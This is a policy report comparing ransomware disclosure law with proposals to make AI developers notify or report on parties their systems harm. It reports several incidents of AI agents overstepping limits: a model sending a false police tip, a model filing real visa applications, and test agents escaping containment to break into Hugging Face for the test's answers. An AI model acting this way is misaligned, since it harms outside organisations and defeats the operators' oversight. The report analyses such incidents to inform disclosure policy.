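# Under-reporting of ransomware and the case for making AI developers tell those their systems harm

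## Ransomware, breach notices and AI incidents: the basic concepts

Ransomware is malicious software, or an intrusion, that criminals use to demand payment by locking the victim's computer systems, threatening to publish stolen data, or both. Nobody knows how many attacks take place, because most of the evidence comes from the criminals, who have reasons to lie, and from victims, who may prefer not to report an attack. Laws in the United States and Europe require organisations to disclose attacks and data thefts. Some of these laws require them to notify a government agency, and others the people whose data was stolen.

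Artificial intelligence now poses a similar problem. An AI system can harm people who never used it, and the company that trained it (the developer) may be the only party that knows. In 2026 several developers disclosed that their models had broken into outside organisations' systems during tests. Whether the law should require developers to notify anyone their systems harm is a new question, but most of the ideas needed to discuss it come from ransomware and data breaches.

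### How a ransomware attack runs

Several criminals usually share the work of a ransomware attack. CERT.br, Brazil's national computer emergency response team, describes the roles in this arrangement, known as "ransomware as a service". Operators write and maintain the malicious code, handle negotiation and payment, and run the leak site, a website where the group names victims and publishes their data. Affiliates carry out the attacks and take a percentage of the ransom. They may buy access to a victim's network from an initial access broker, who has already broken in. Several people can therefore know about an intrusion well before the victim does.

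In *Understanding the adversary*, IBM's incident responders divide most ransomware attacks into five stages. The attackers first gain access, for instance with a stolen password or through an unpatched flaw. They then install tools that let them keep that access. Next they explore the network, collect more passwords and move from machine to machine. After that they gather valuable data and copy it out, which security specialists call exfiltration. They run the ransomware only in the last stage.

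During the first three stages, usually only the attackers know about the attack. The victim often has evidence of the break-in but hasn't read it. Huntress' *Anatomy of a Ransomware Attack* says that signs are frequently present in the victim's own logs, the automatic records of activity on its machines. Huntress sells security monitoring, so it has an interest in making this claim, but the claim is plausible. TechTarget's *7 stages of the ransomware lifecycle* notes that security software often first detects something wrong when data is stolen. A few technical staff may then learn of the attack, but an alert about a large outgoing transfer does not show whose data was taken, and working that out can take much longer.

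Encryption, which scrambles files so that nobody can read them without a key, is the stage people notice. Huntress describes attackers who wait for a night or a holiday, when few staff are on duty, and delete local backups before encrypting files. They leave a ransom note that offers a decryption key and a promise not to leak the stolen data. By the next morning the victim's whole workforce knows. Customers may notice an outage, but it looks much the same to them whether or not anyone has copied their records. Some groups skip encryption and only threaten to publish the stolen data. There may then be no outage, and the victim may learn of the theft from the extortion message.

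The victim and the attackers then negotiate by email, by instant message or on a web page that the attackers set up. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that victims seldom pay the first demand in full and usually bargain it down. By this stage, lawyers, insurers, forensic investigators and sometimes professional negotiators also know about the attack. They all work for the victim or its insurer, and most are bound to keep it confidential.

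Whether the victim pays largely determines what outsiders learn next. A victim that pays can hope to stay off the leak site, but it has only the criminals' promise. If it refuses, the group will usually name it there and publish the data, and journalists, researchers and the people whose data was stolen can then learn of the attack. Leak sites are among the main sources for counts of ransomware attacks, so those counts can miss victims that pay.

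### Four audiences for disclosure

A victim can disclose an incident, by choice or because it has to, to four audiences. Authorities, such as the police, a regulator or a national cybersecurity agency, want to investigate and to warn others. Affected parties, the people and organisations that the incident harmed or exposed, want to protect themselves. Investors want to know how the incident will affect the company's value. The public, which includes researchers, journalists and possible future victims, wants to know how common such incidents are and who handles them badly.

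Suppose attackers copy the records of 40,000 patients from a chain of dental clinics and then lock its booking system. The chain pays the ransom and reports the attack to the national cybersecurity agency, which keeps the report confidential. Because the chain is publicly traded, it also tells investors that a "cybersecurity incident" interrupted business and will cost about $3 million. A newspaper reports this, so the public learns that somebody attacked the chain. A patient who reads the article still cannot tell whether the thieves have her records, and a former patient who has moved abroad never sees it. If the chain had told only its patients, they could have watched their bank accounts, but the agency would have had no technical details to help it warn other clinics.

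A report is information given to a public authority, whether or not the authority later publishes it. A notice goes directly to a person or organisation affected by the incident. In AI policy, "incident reporting" nearly always has the first meaning. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), slides from a workshop at NIST, the US standards institute, defines it as a formal notification to a designated government body. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, likewise concentrates on reports to an independent outside organisation. A law on AI incident reporting can therefore work as its drafters intended and still leave the people harmed uninformed.

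US government guidance from October 2026 keeps the audiences separate. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), lists ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents. "Super intelligence" is the current administration's term for advanced AI. Coordinating with affected parties, notifying government and sharing information publicly are three separate practices, but no practice is devoted to investors.

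### Where breach notification came from

The duty to tell people when their data is breached began in California. In 2002 a hacker stole the personal information of 265,000 state employees, and the legislature responded with SB 1386, according to Recording Law's *California Data Breach Notification Laws*. The governor signed the bill on 25 September 2002, and it took effect on 1 July 2003. Under the California Legislature's *SB 1386* (2002), state agencies must tell California residents when an unauthorised person has acquired their computerised personal data. The same duty applies to any person or business that does business in California and owns or licenses such data.

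The law requires notice when a company reasonably believes a breach has occurred, even if it is not certain, as Skinner (2003) explained in *California's Database Breach Notification Security Act*. Residents do not have to show a loss, and the company owes notice even if its security was excellent and it was not at fault. A business that stores data it does not own must tell the data's owner, as an article from the computing association USENIX noted. If thieves steal data from a hosting company, for example, the hosting company must tell the retailer whose files it stores, and the retailer must tell its customers.

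Other states copied the idea over the next sixteen years, ending with Alabama in 2018. Notices to consumers are now probably the most familiar part of cybersecurity law, according to Dempsey in *IAPP updates its US state breach notice resource*, a guide to the state laws from an association of privacy professionals.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018, imposes a similar duty. It sets different thresholds for two of the four audiences. An organisation must report a personal data breach to the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. It has to tell the affected individuals only if the risk to them is high, and must then do so without undue delay.

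### The parts of a disclosure duty

California's breach notification law did not at first specify what a notice should contain or set a fixed deadline for sending one. A 2011 amendment specified the contents and also required notice to the state's Attorney General, according to EPIC's *California Passes Updated Data Breach Legislation* (2011). Businesses had to notify residents without unreasonable delay, and since January 2026 they have had to do so within 30 days of discovering a breach.

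A complete disclosure duty specifies seven things: who must disclose, which facts require disclosure (the trigger), how soon, to whom, with what content, under what penalty, and with what protection for the party that discloses. The table applies this list to California's current law and to a federal law with a different purpose, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act. Congress passed the federal act in 2022 for operators of essential services such as power and water. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) gives the act's deadlines as 72 hours for a substantial incident and 24 hours for a ransom payment. According to Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026), the detailed rule that will put the duty into force was still awaiting White House review on 10 November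 2026.

| Part of the duty | California's breach law | Federal critical infrastructure act |
|---|---|---|
| Who must disclose | Businesses and state agencies that hold residents' personal data | Operators of critical infrastructure that the rule covers |
| Trigger | Reasonable belief that an unauthorised person acquired the data | Reasonable belief that a substantial incident occurred; payment of a ransom |
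| Deadline | 30 days from discovery for businesses | 72 hours for an incident; 24 hours for a payment |
| Recipient | Affected residents; the Attorney General too in larger breaches | CISA |
| Content | What happened, which types of data, how to reach credit agencies | Technical account of the attack; details of any ransom |
| Penalty | Injured customers may sue for damages | Subpoena, which a court can enforce |
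| Protection for the discloser | No general safe harbour | Limits on the use of a report in court and by regulators |

The parts depend on one another and on the purpose of the disclosure. Healey (2026), in *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?*, argues that governments should first decide which actions and decisions a report is meant to support, then set the deadline and content to suit. An agency that wants to warn other hospitals needs a few technical details within hours and can tolerate mistakes. A patient needs to know which records were taken and what to do about it, and a hasty notice that gets this wrong may be worse than one that arrives a week later. Healey argues that attempts to harmonise the existing rules have failed because they neglected purpose. The US government counts 22 federal agencies with cyber reporting requirements, only three of which accept another agency's form.

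The effect of deadlines also depends on when they start to run. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a case in which a model under test at the AI company Anthropic sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September, and the department heard in early October. The police complained of a delay of roughly two months. Most of that delay came before detection, so a 72-hour deadline that ran from detection would not have prevented it.

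Protection for the discloser is the part outsiders most easily overlook. A candid report may set out what failed, when the company found out and which safeguards fell short. Hoefer points out that this information helps anyone who wants to prevent the next incident, but may help a plaintiff or prosecutor just as much. A safe harbour is a rule that limits how a report can be used against the party that made it.

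Disclosure can also happen without any duty to disclose. CSET distinguishes mandatory reporting from voluntary reporting, which guidelines encourage but nobody enforces, and from citizen reporting, in which journalists, watchdogs and members of the public record incidents themselves. A voluntary scheme can specify what triggers a report, who receives it and even when it is due, but it has no penalty for failing to report.

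### What counts as an AI incident

The usual definition of an AI incident comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy democracies. Its *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024) defines one as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm. The harm may be injury to people, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of human or other legal rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm, but has not yet done so, is an AI hazard. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) also defines incidents by their effects. The OECD paper leaves open how bad an incident must be to count as serious, on the ground that this depends on context, so anyone drafting a reporting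 trigger has to decide.

NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists three ways AI can cause harm: misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. A malfunction is a failure at the assigned task, such as a medical chatbot giving a patient the wrong dose. Misuse requires a person with bad intentions and a system that works well enough to serve them. *From deepfake scams to biased AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, opens with the example of a woman caught in a scam that used Brad Pitt's name.

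Unintended actions, the newest of these, happen when an AI agent does something nobody asked for. An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as sending messages, running programs or filling in forms. Hoefer recounts how Anthropic told a model to complete a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. Between May and August 2026 it filed 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed.

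NIST, NSA and CISA use the term "control incident" for an event in which an AI agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker directed, and in doing so breaches the limits the operator set on its task or the measures that keep it under human oversight. If an agent obeys instructions that a criminal hid in a web page, the criminal directed the action, so the case counts as misuse. Many control incidents will affect nobody outside the company, so there will be nobody to notify.

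These cases differ from an ordinary data breach, in which the company that loses its customers' data to a thief is itself a victim. In a control incident, as Hoefer notes, the AI system is the source, and any computer system it enters is the target. The developer's records may be the only way to connect the two. In a misuse case, the developer is less directly involved because a criminal chose the target, but it may still be able to see from its records what the criminal did.

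Breach laws already require a company to tell people when someone else has harmed them through its systems. Should an AI developer that learns its own system has harmed a person or organisation have to tell them?

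## Three views on who should be told when AI causes harm

One view is that a developer must tell the people and organisations its AI system has harmed. Another is that it should report to a public authority, which would keep most of the information confidential. The third is that there should be no new duty, leaving disclosure to the developer's judgement and compensation to the courts. Few people hold any of these views in a pure form, and the first two are compatible, since European data protection law already requires both notices and reports.

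Suppose a developer is testing an AI agent, and the agent breaks into the booking system of a small travel agency and copies its customer list. Three weeks later the developer finds the break-in in its logs, but the agency hasn't noticed it. Under a duty of direct notice, the developer would have to tell the agency about the break-in. Under a reporting duty, it would have to tell a government office, which might or might not tell the agency. With neither duty, the developer could choose whether to tell anyone, and the agency could sue if it found out.

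### Direct notice to those harmed

Most proposals for AI incident disclosure stop at reports to government. A bill introduced in the US House of Representatives on 25 June 2026 is typical. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) says it would make developers of the most advanced models report dangerous capabilities. According to InternetUA's *У США хочуть зобов’язати AI-компанії повідомляти про небезпечні збої* (2026), they would have to report to the Commerce Department within seven days of discovery, with fines of up to $2 million. In the most dangerous cases, the department would have 48 hours to inform Congress. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) describes a proposal from the Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, for a national database to which companies would report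 incidents. Under both schemes, developers would report to the government, not to the travel agency.

The White House has come a little closer to making developers tell the people their systems harm. Its new Super Intelligence Force told developers to disclose incidents with their models immediately and promptly remedy any harm, according to Hoefer. It is hard to remedy harm without contacting whoever suffered it. But the task force then asked Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, to design a process for developers to flag incidents to federal officials. The federal guidance that asks developers to coordinate with affected parties is voluntary.

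The case for direct notice therefore draws on arguments made mostly for other purposes. One is based on a right to know. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares 1,901 AI incidents with what the companies involved had disclosed to investors. It separates "AI actors", the organisations that provide or deploy a system, from "AI subjects", the people and groups the system affects. Subjects bear the harm but depend on actors to prevent it. One could easily go on to argue that a developer owes people an account of what its system did to them, even if they can do nothing about it. California's breach law is somewhat similar, since residents do not have to show a loss to be notified.

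The share of S&P 500 companies that named AI as a material risk in their annual reports rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025, according to figures in *Whose Risks Count?*. But companies use these reports to tell investors about kinds of risk, and the legal test for what to include is whether it would matter to an investor. A break-in at one travel agency would almost never matter to the investors of a large AI company.

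A more practical argument is that people who know about a harm can limit it. *Who’s Afraid of the SEC?* (2023), by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council think tank, contrasts American state breach laws, which inform consumers so that they can guard against identity theft, with most federal disclosure rules, which inform regulators so that they can manage risk. Ben Colman, co-founder of the deepfake detection company Reality Defender, told Bloomberg Government that when organisations do not have to announce a breach, consumers first hear of it from an alert that their information is on the dark web, where criminals trade stolen data. Until then, he said, the hackers are "the only ones that know". He also expects a disclosure requirement to make everyone further up the supply chain fix problems sooner.

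The travel agency could change its passwords, check whether the agent had altered any bookings and warn its customers. The argument is weaker when the recipient can no longer do anything about the harm. A letter would do little to protect a patient who took one wrong dose on a chatbot's advice a year ago and has since recovered.

The developer may also be the only party that knows. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI revealed that its own models were responsible. During an internal test of hacking ability, agents built on two of them had escaped a closed environment and broken into Hugging Face to get the test's answers. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) lists about a dozen questions the episode left open, including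 how quickly OpenAI alerted the affected parties. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion itself, but a small travel agency probably would not have.

But developers do not always know more. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) describes cases where a developer sees a dangerous event, such as a model helping somebody with a chemical or biological weapon, but cannot see any harm that follows because it happens outside the developer's systems. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. They argue that some harms are so diffuse that developers and deployers will learn of them only from the people affected.

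People also tend to complain to the company they dealt with directly. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim cite a European Commission poll in which consumers who had problems with a product told the retailer or service provider 81% of the time, the manufacturer 26% of the time and a government agency 10% of the time. With AI, the company people deal with may be a deployer that has built a service on someone else's model. A duty that fell only on developers would miss harms reported only to the deployer, unless the deployer had to pass those reports on.

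Notice would also help people get compensation. In October 2026 Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress from Massachusetts, proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). This would help little if people did not know they had a claim. Someone who loses money because an AI agent altered a record may see only an unexplained error on a statement, and may have no way to trace it without the developer's logs. Developers have a reason to resist a duty to notify, since it could lead to more lawsuits against them.

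### Confidential reports to an authority

Much AI policy concerns dangers for which notifying individuals makes little sense. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reported that the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a framework for "catastrophic" AI risks on the same day a House Democrat floated a draft to help people harmed by AI sue developers. If a model helps somebody prepare a biological attack, there are no victims to notify yet, and the useful party to tell is an agency that can stop the attack. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that a developer that discovers an incident quickly notify a government agency, which would coordinate containment if necessary, and that the two stay in contact throughout.

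Public health has a precedent for reporting before much harm has occurred. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* notes that the World Health Organization's rules require a country to report even a single case of smallpox. Hospitals also report incidents that cause little or no harm. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. An incident that harms nobody produces no notices, so a system that relied on notices alone would provide no way to learn from it.

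An authority can also see patterns that no single victim could. Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society told Bloomberg Government that companies could find root causes if they could see several incidents together. Jeanmarie would require reports of deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure, and threats involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, but would make reporting voluntary for near misses and operational failures. Sean McGregor, who launched the public AI Incident Database, argued that without good government statistics people will blame the most responsible company for harm done by the least responsible. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) calls a system for reporting adverse events a critical first step towards using data to weigh the costs and benefits of regulation.

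Arnold and Llerena give the fullest account of what reports should contain. They start from what outsiders could not learn about the Hugging Face break-in: how hard it was for the agents to escape the test environment, what instructions and incentives OpenAI had given them, how their safeguards differed from those on the models OpenAI sells, and how much work it took to stop the agents. They would also ask when OpenAI detected the breach, whether it had seen similar incidents before, whether any harm was continuing, and what it would change before it restarted testing. The AI laws now in force in US states require little more than a date and a brief summary. Because officials often cannot know which details they need until something has gone wrong, Arnold and Llerena want regulators to have the power to make rules and investigate.

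They would also change what triggers a report. They think state laws arguably did not require OpenAI to report the break-in, because most reportable categories require serious harm and the remaining one depends on contested ideas such as deception by a model. They would instead require a report when an event is likely to change what the government or the public believes about the risks. An event might qualify because nobody expected it, because it revealed advanced abilities in biology or hacking, or because safety measures had failed. Theft of a model, or loss of control over one, would count even if it caused no harm. Some kinds of incident would drop off the list once everyone understood them.

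This trigger makes sense for an agency that wants to learn, but it suits victims less well, because a familiar kind of incident can hurt someone as badly as a new one.

To limit the burden of reporting, Arnold and Llerena would have companies report most incidents periodically, and report quickly only the few that need an urgent response. A company still dealing with a problem could send a brief notice first and the details later. The law could let companies combine and anonymise reports, and would need clear rules to protect their trade secrets. Arnold and Llerena also want states to share information with their governors and legislatures and with the federal government, which would exchange selected reports with close allies. Where appropriate, the government could also warn the public and vulnerable companies, since many companies' software may have the same flaw. The travel agency might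 hear about the break-in this way, if an official decided to tell it.

CSET argues that mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting each fall short on their own. Healthcare relied on voluntary reports, which missed incidents and produced data that researchers could not compare. CSET would therefore require companies to report certain incidents and give everyone else an easy way to report the rest. It also wants an independent agency to investigate significant incidents, as transport safety boards do after crashes. In a follow-up paper, CSET says a mandatory report should contain the type of incident, the nature and severity of the harm, technical data, the circumstances, and the affected entities and individuals.

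An agency that held such reports would often know whom to warn. It would learn less from other reporting templates. Sidhu and colleagues found that the European Commission's template covers affected users, whereas the OECD's covers a broader range of people and organisations, including children, trade unions and businesses. The travel agency never used the developer's system, so a form limited to users could leave it out. Citizen reporting does not fill this gap, because people can report an AI incident only if they realise AI was involved.

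Supporters of confidential reporting often point to aviation. Since 1975, American aviation workers have been able to report safety problems, including their own mistakes, to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates the airlines, but it handed the system to NASA to run, and NASA has no power to punish them. NASA removes identifying details, and the FAA cannot use the reports in enforcement, with certain exceptions. The system has received more than two million reports and, according to Wei and Heim, has revealed information that no other source had.

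*Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) cites a 2014 European Union aviation regulation that combines mandatory and voluntary reporting. The regulation requires de-identification and applies a principle called "just culture", which protects people from punishment for honest mistakes but not for gross negligence. The paper suggests a similar approach for the EU's AI Act. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) proposes widening the Act's reporting duty to all types of incident. It also suggests offering firms that voluntarily report near misses liability protection, or credit with regulators for good faith.

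Aviation's success has been hard to copy. The Federal Railroad Administration set up a similar programme, also with NASA, but only 23 of about 800 American railroads took part, and some later withdrew because they thought it ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI companies would be keener. Developers compete hard and have been reluctant to share technical details. AI harms occur in many industries. Unions help to run some of the FAA's other programmes, but AI workers have almost none. A regulator that worked as closely with developers as the FAA does with airlines might end up serving their interests. Reports would probably be harder to keep anonymous, too. Thousands of pilots could have written a given report, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, so the description of an incident might identify the company.

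Protecting the company that reports can also disadvantage whoever it harmed. If the agency that receives a report must keep the developer's identity secret, the travel agency cannot learn who broke into its systems. A law could make an exception for affected parties or add a separate duty to notify them, but either would weaken the protection meant to make the developer candid. More generally, Wei and Heim write that few systems try both to learn from incidents and to hold companies responsible for them, because the two goals often require opposite designs.

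### Voluntary disclosure and liability law

The United States is close to this position now. Merken and Scarcella (2026) explained in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that the country has no broad legal requirement for AI developers to disclose dangerous model behaviour publicly. State laws on frontier AI such as New York's do not require public disclosure either, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026).

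People who would leave matters roughly there seldom oppose all reporting. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Bloomberg Government that disclosure mandates can backfire and produce information that is not very useful, but he would accept "a more focused approach on critical incidents". Similarly, the Frontier Model Forum (2026), the leading developers' association, wants legal reporting duties to have precise definitions and thinks voluntary channels are better suited to less serious events and early warning signs.

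The Forum already runs such a channel. In March 2025 its member firms agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats to their models and dangerous capabilities. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have taken part in the first phase. Recipients may use what they learn only to make AI safer and more secure. The Forum argues that companies stop sharing if they fear penalties, lawsuits or helping competitors. It reports concrete improvements from the first year but does not describe them. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit critical of the AI companies, said the details of how the agreement was implemented and used were unclear. The information passes between developers, so a travel agency would not receive it.

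Under this approach, people who suffer harm rely on the courts. A developer that has to pay for the damage its systems do has a reason to prevent it, and a reason to warn people early if a warning will reduce what it owes. Legislators do not have to guess in advance which incidents will matter. But the approach depends on victims being able to find out who harmed them. Trahan's bill also suggests that at least one legislator thinks it is too hard for third parties to sue under present law.

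Thierer said that mandatory reporting could lead to lawsuits. Jeanmarie told Bloomberg Government that a well-designed system would reduce that risk, because a company that had taken part, learned from other firms' incidents and made improvements could show a court that it had acted reasonably.

Cost and duplication are the most familiar objections to new duties, and they count mainly against reports to government. Healey cites the federal government's tally of 13 forms and 10 websites for reporting cyber incidents. Companies may also have to send notices in every state with affected residents and file reports abroad, including in India, which allows only six hours. According to *GAO report spotlights industry’s concerns about overlapping cybersecurity regulations* (Geller, 2026), representatives of three critical infrastructure sectors told the Government Accountability Office, which audits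 federal programmes for Congress, that conflicting and redundant rules made their jobs much more difficult. The law firm Wiley argued in *Cyber Proposals Should Reject Impractical Obligations and Victim Shaming* that mandatory reporting would do little to reduce attacks while burdening the companies that suffer them. It added that 24 hours is too short to report facts reliably in many incidents.

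One reply comes from *AI Can (Mostly) Solve Cyber Regulatory Harmonization and Efficiency* (Pearl, 2026), which argues that duplicated rules matter less than ever now that AI can handle much of the compliance work. AI can help with the forms, but a company still has to work out what happened and whom it affected. The other reply is that Wiley's complaint about burdening victims is weaker when the company that must report is the one whose system did the damage.

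Another worry is that too many disclosures will hide the important ones. *Report Smarter, Not Harder*, by the security company HackerOne, compares the proposed federal definition of a "substantial" cyber incident to a fire alarm that goes off whenever someone burns toast. HackerOne fears that analysts would have to search through reports of trivial events for the few that matter. The Forum expects the same result from broad AI reporting duties. Likewise, if developers had to write to everyone who received a wrong answer from a chatbot, people might soon stop reading the letters, including one that warned of a dangerous dose.

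Disclosure can also help attackers. In 2022 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator, proposed that listed companies disclose material cyber incidents within four business days. *‘Cyclops Blink’ Shows Why the SEC’s Proposed Cybersecurity Disclosure Rule...* (Hondagneu-Messner, McInerney and Raul, 2022) objected that the proposal made no exception for active police investigations. An early announcement might alert intruders that investigators had found them. The final rule, adopted in 2023, allows a delay if the Attorney General finds a substantial risk to national security or public safety. Similarly, an AI developer that published how somebody had tricked its model into assisting a crime might teach others the trick before it had a remedy. This objection applies mostly to public statements, since a private letter to one travel agency gives attackers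 much less information.

Trade secrets, by contrast, are mainly a problem for detailed reports. Answering Arnold and Llerena's questions about instructions, safeguards and test environments would reveal much about how a developer works, while the travel agency only needs to know what the agent did on its systems and when. *Beyond Predictable Paths* accepts that fear of exposing intellectual property can lead to under-reporting, and gives the weak verification of the biological weapons treaty as an example. It cites European aviation, where reports must be de-identified, as evidence that the problem is manageable.

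Finally, a developer that has to disclose whatever its monitoring finds might monitor less to reduce its exposure. Arnold and Llerena, who favour mandatory reports, take this risk seriously. If a reporting duty applies only when a company carries out a risk assessment, and the law sets no minimum standard for the assessment, the company has a reason to skip it or do it badly. They propose setting a minimum standard. Wei and Heim cite research suggesting that firms may deliberately keep fewer records if they fear that a court will see them. Companies can have that fear even without a duty to disclose, so the problem also affects a system that relies on liability law.

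### What each disclosure is for

Healey objects to badly designed reporting duties rather than to reporting itself, though opponents of new duties can find plenty to quote from him. He ranks cyber incident reporting "among the most burdensome and disharmonized of all regulations". He would first ask what decisions a report is meant to support, and AI policy has not settled that question. Sidhu and colleagues list the purposes of incident reports among the field's open problems, and they attribute differences over what technical information to collect to a lack of consensus on those purposes.

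In the travel agency's case, Healey's question has a different answer for each recipient. To decide whether to take its booking system offline and what to tell its customers, the agency needs a plain account soon, with dates and a list of the files the agent copied. A government office has to decide whether other companies share the weakness and whether the developer's tests are safe to continue. It needs technical detail, some of which it may have to keep secret, and can often wait longer for the full explanation. A court deciding on damages needs evidence of what the developer knew and when. A single document is unlikely to serve all three well. A legislature could reasonably create more than one duty, or conclude that only some of these decisions justify compelling a company to disclose.

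### Five disputed questions

People on all sides could accept Healey's test and still disagree, because they give different answers to five questions about what would happen under each arrangement.

1. **How much goes unreported when disclosure is largely left to the parties involved?** Ransomware provides the longest record. The more attacks stay hidden, the weaker the case for relying on voluntary disclosure.

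2. **Why do the parties that know stay silent?** Supporters of the aviation model think that people mostly fear punishment, so protection will draw out reports. If companies mainly fear losing customers, or see nothing to gain from speaking, protection from regulators may not be enough.

3. **Do disclosure laws work?** For notices, this depends on whether recipients protect themselves and whether companies improve their security. For reports, it depends on whether companies comply and whether agencies do anything useful with what they receive.

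4. **Do voluntary disclosure and the AI laws already in force reach the people harmed?** The break-ins of 2026 are the best test so far, because they show whom developers told, how long they took and what the law required of them.

5. **Can the breach notification model fit harm caused by AI?** A company that loses a customer database usually has a list of the people in it. An AI developer may not know whom its system harmed, or whether its system caused the harm at all.

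## How much ransomware goes unreported, and what that does to estimates of harm

In the year to March 2026, 323 organisations reported ransomware attacks to Report Fraud, the British police's national reporting service. Computer Weekly's *UK businesses fear stigma of ransomware* gives their combined losses as £270,000, or about £836 each. When the security company Sophos surveyed victims in 17 countries in early 2026, the median organisation had spent $375,000 on recovery. Most of the gap probably comes from which victims came forward and which costs they counted, since real differences between British and other victims could hardly explain one that wide.

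### Who is missing from each source

Police records are almost always too low because they miss every victim that doesn't call the police. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 3,611 ransomware complaints to the bureau's online reporting centre in 2025, with losses of $32.3 million, or about $8,950 each. The FBI says the loss figure is low because it normally leaves out lost business, staff time, wages, equipment and the cost of outside help, and because some victims give no figure. The count also leaves out victims that went straight to an FBI field office. BlackFog, which sells software to prevent data theft, counted 3,768 American victims on leak sites in 2025 that had not publicly disclosed an attack. That is more than the FBI's total, even though the criminals compile these sites themselves and leave out many victims that paid.

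Counts based on leak sites can be too high or too low. The research company Comparitech counted 2,627 attacks claimed by ransomware groups in the third quarter of 2026, a record, according to Coker's *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks* (2026). In ITPro's *Ransomware attacks are rising*, the security company Check Point warned that groups increasingly invent victims to look more dangerous, while victims that pay quickly usually stay off the sites. Settra, a group that appeared in June 2026, listed 22 victims in four days but offered evidence of a break-in for only half of them, according to BlackFog's *Beneath The Surface* (2026). A single campaign can also distort the total. In early 2025, the Cl0p group posted more than 300 victims of one software flaw, which raised Check Point's monthly average from about 650 to 760.

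Different companies' leak-site counts often agree, but this is weak evidence that the counts are right. For the first quarter of 2026, Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware* (2026) gives 2,122 victims and BlackFog gives 2,160. Both companies read the same sites, so they miss the same victims and may count the same made-up ones.

Incident-response firms, which help victims investigate and recover, see attacks that never become public and victims that pay, but only among clients who can afford them. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* reports that only about 5% of the firm's cases in the second quarter of 2026 came from organisations with ten or fewer employees, though most businesses are that small. Clients also differ between firms. Two groups, Akira and Qilin, accounted for almost half the ransomware cases that the response firm S-RM handled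 in 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Key takeaways from the S‑RM Cyber Incident Insights Report 2026* (2026). In Coveware's figures for the following spring, Akira accounted for 8% and Qilin was not in the top five. Some of that difference may be due to timing, but neither caseload reliably represents ransomware in general.

Insurers' counts are low as well, because they leave out victims without a policy and losses too small to claim. Their trends are harder to interpret. EconoTimes' *Beazley Finds Ransomware Cases Rose 38% as Exposed Services Were Targeted* (2026) reports that incidents investigated by Beazley Security, an insurer's security business, or reported to it by clients rose by about 38% in the third quarter of 2026. Attacks may have risen that fast, or Beazley may have gained customers.

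Researchers can trace ransom payments without asking victims. Victims usually pay in cryptocurrency, and most cryptocurrencies record every transaction on a public ledger, so researchers can add up the money sent to addresses known to belong to ransomware groups. They miss payments to addresses not yet linked to a group, and they miss every victim that refuses to pay. The second gap is growing. The share of Coveware's clients that paid fell to a record low in the second quarter of 2026, and only 15% paid when the attackers had stolen data without encrypting anything. If those clients are typical, researchers who traced every payment would still miss 85% of such attacks. Because fewer victims are paying, the traced total could fall even as the number of attacks rose.

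Surveys reach victims that told nobody else, but commercial surveys probably overstate how common attacks are. Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) draws on 2,158 IT and security leaders whose organisations ransomware had hit in the previous year, out of a sample of 5,000, which implies that 43% of organisations suffered an attack. That figure includes attacks the victim stopped in time, but attacks that encrypted data still hit 24% of the sample. *Estimating The Number Of Ransomware Attacks* (Meurs, Junger and colleagues, 2025) gives far lower official Dutch figures of 4.0% of large companies in 2021 and 2.3% in 2022. Differences between the countries and years may explain some of the gap, but perhaps victims are also more willing to answer questions about ransomware. Sophos surveyed only organisations with 100 to 5,000 employees, so its results also exclude the smallest and largest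 victims.

### Estimating the attacks that are on no list

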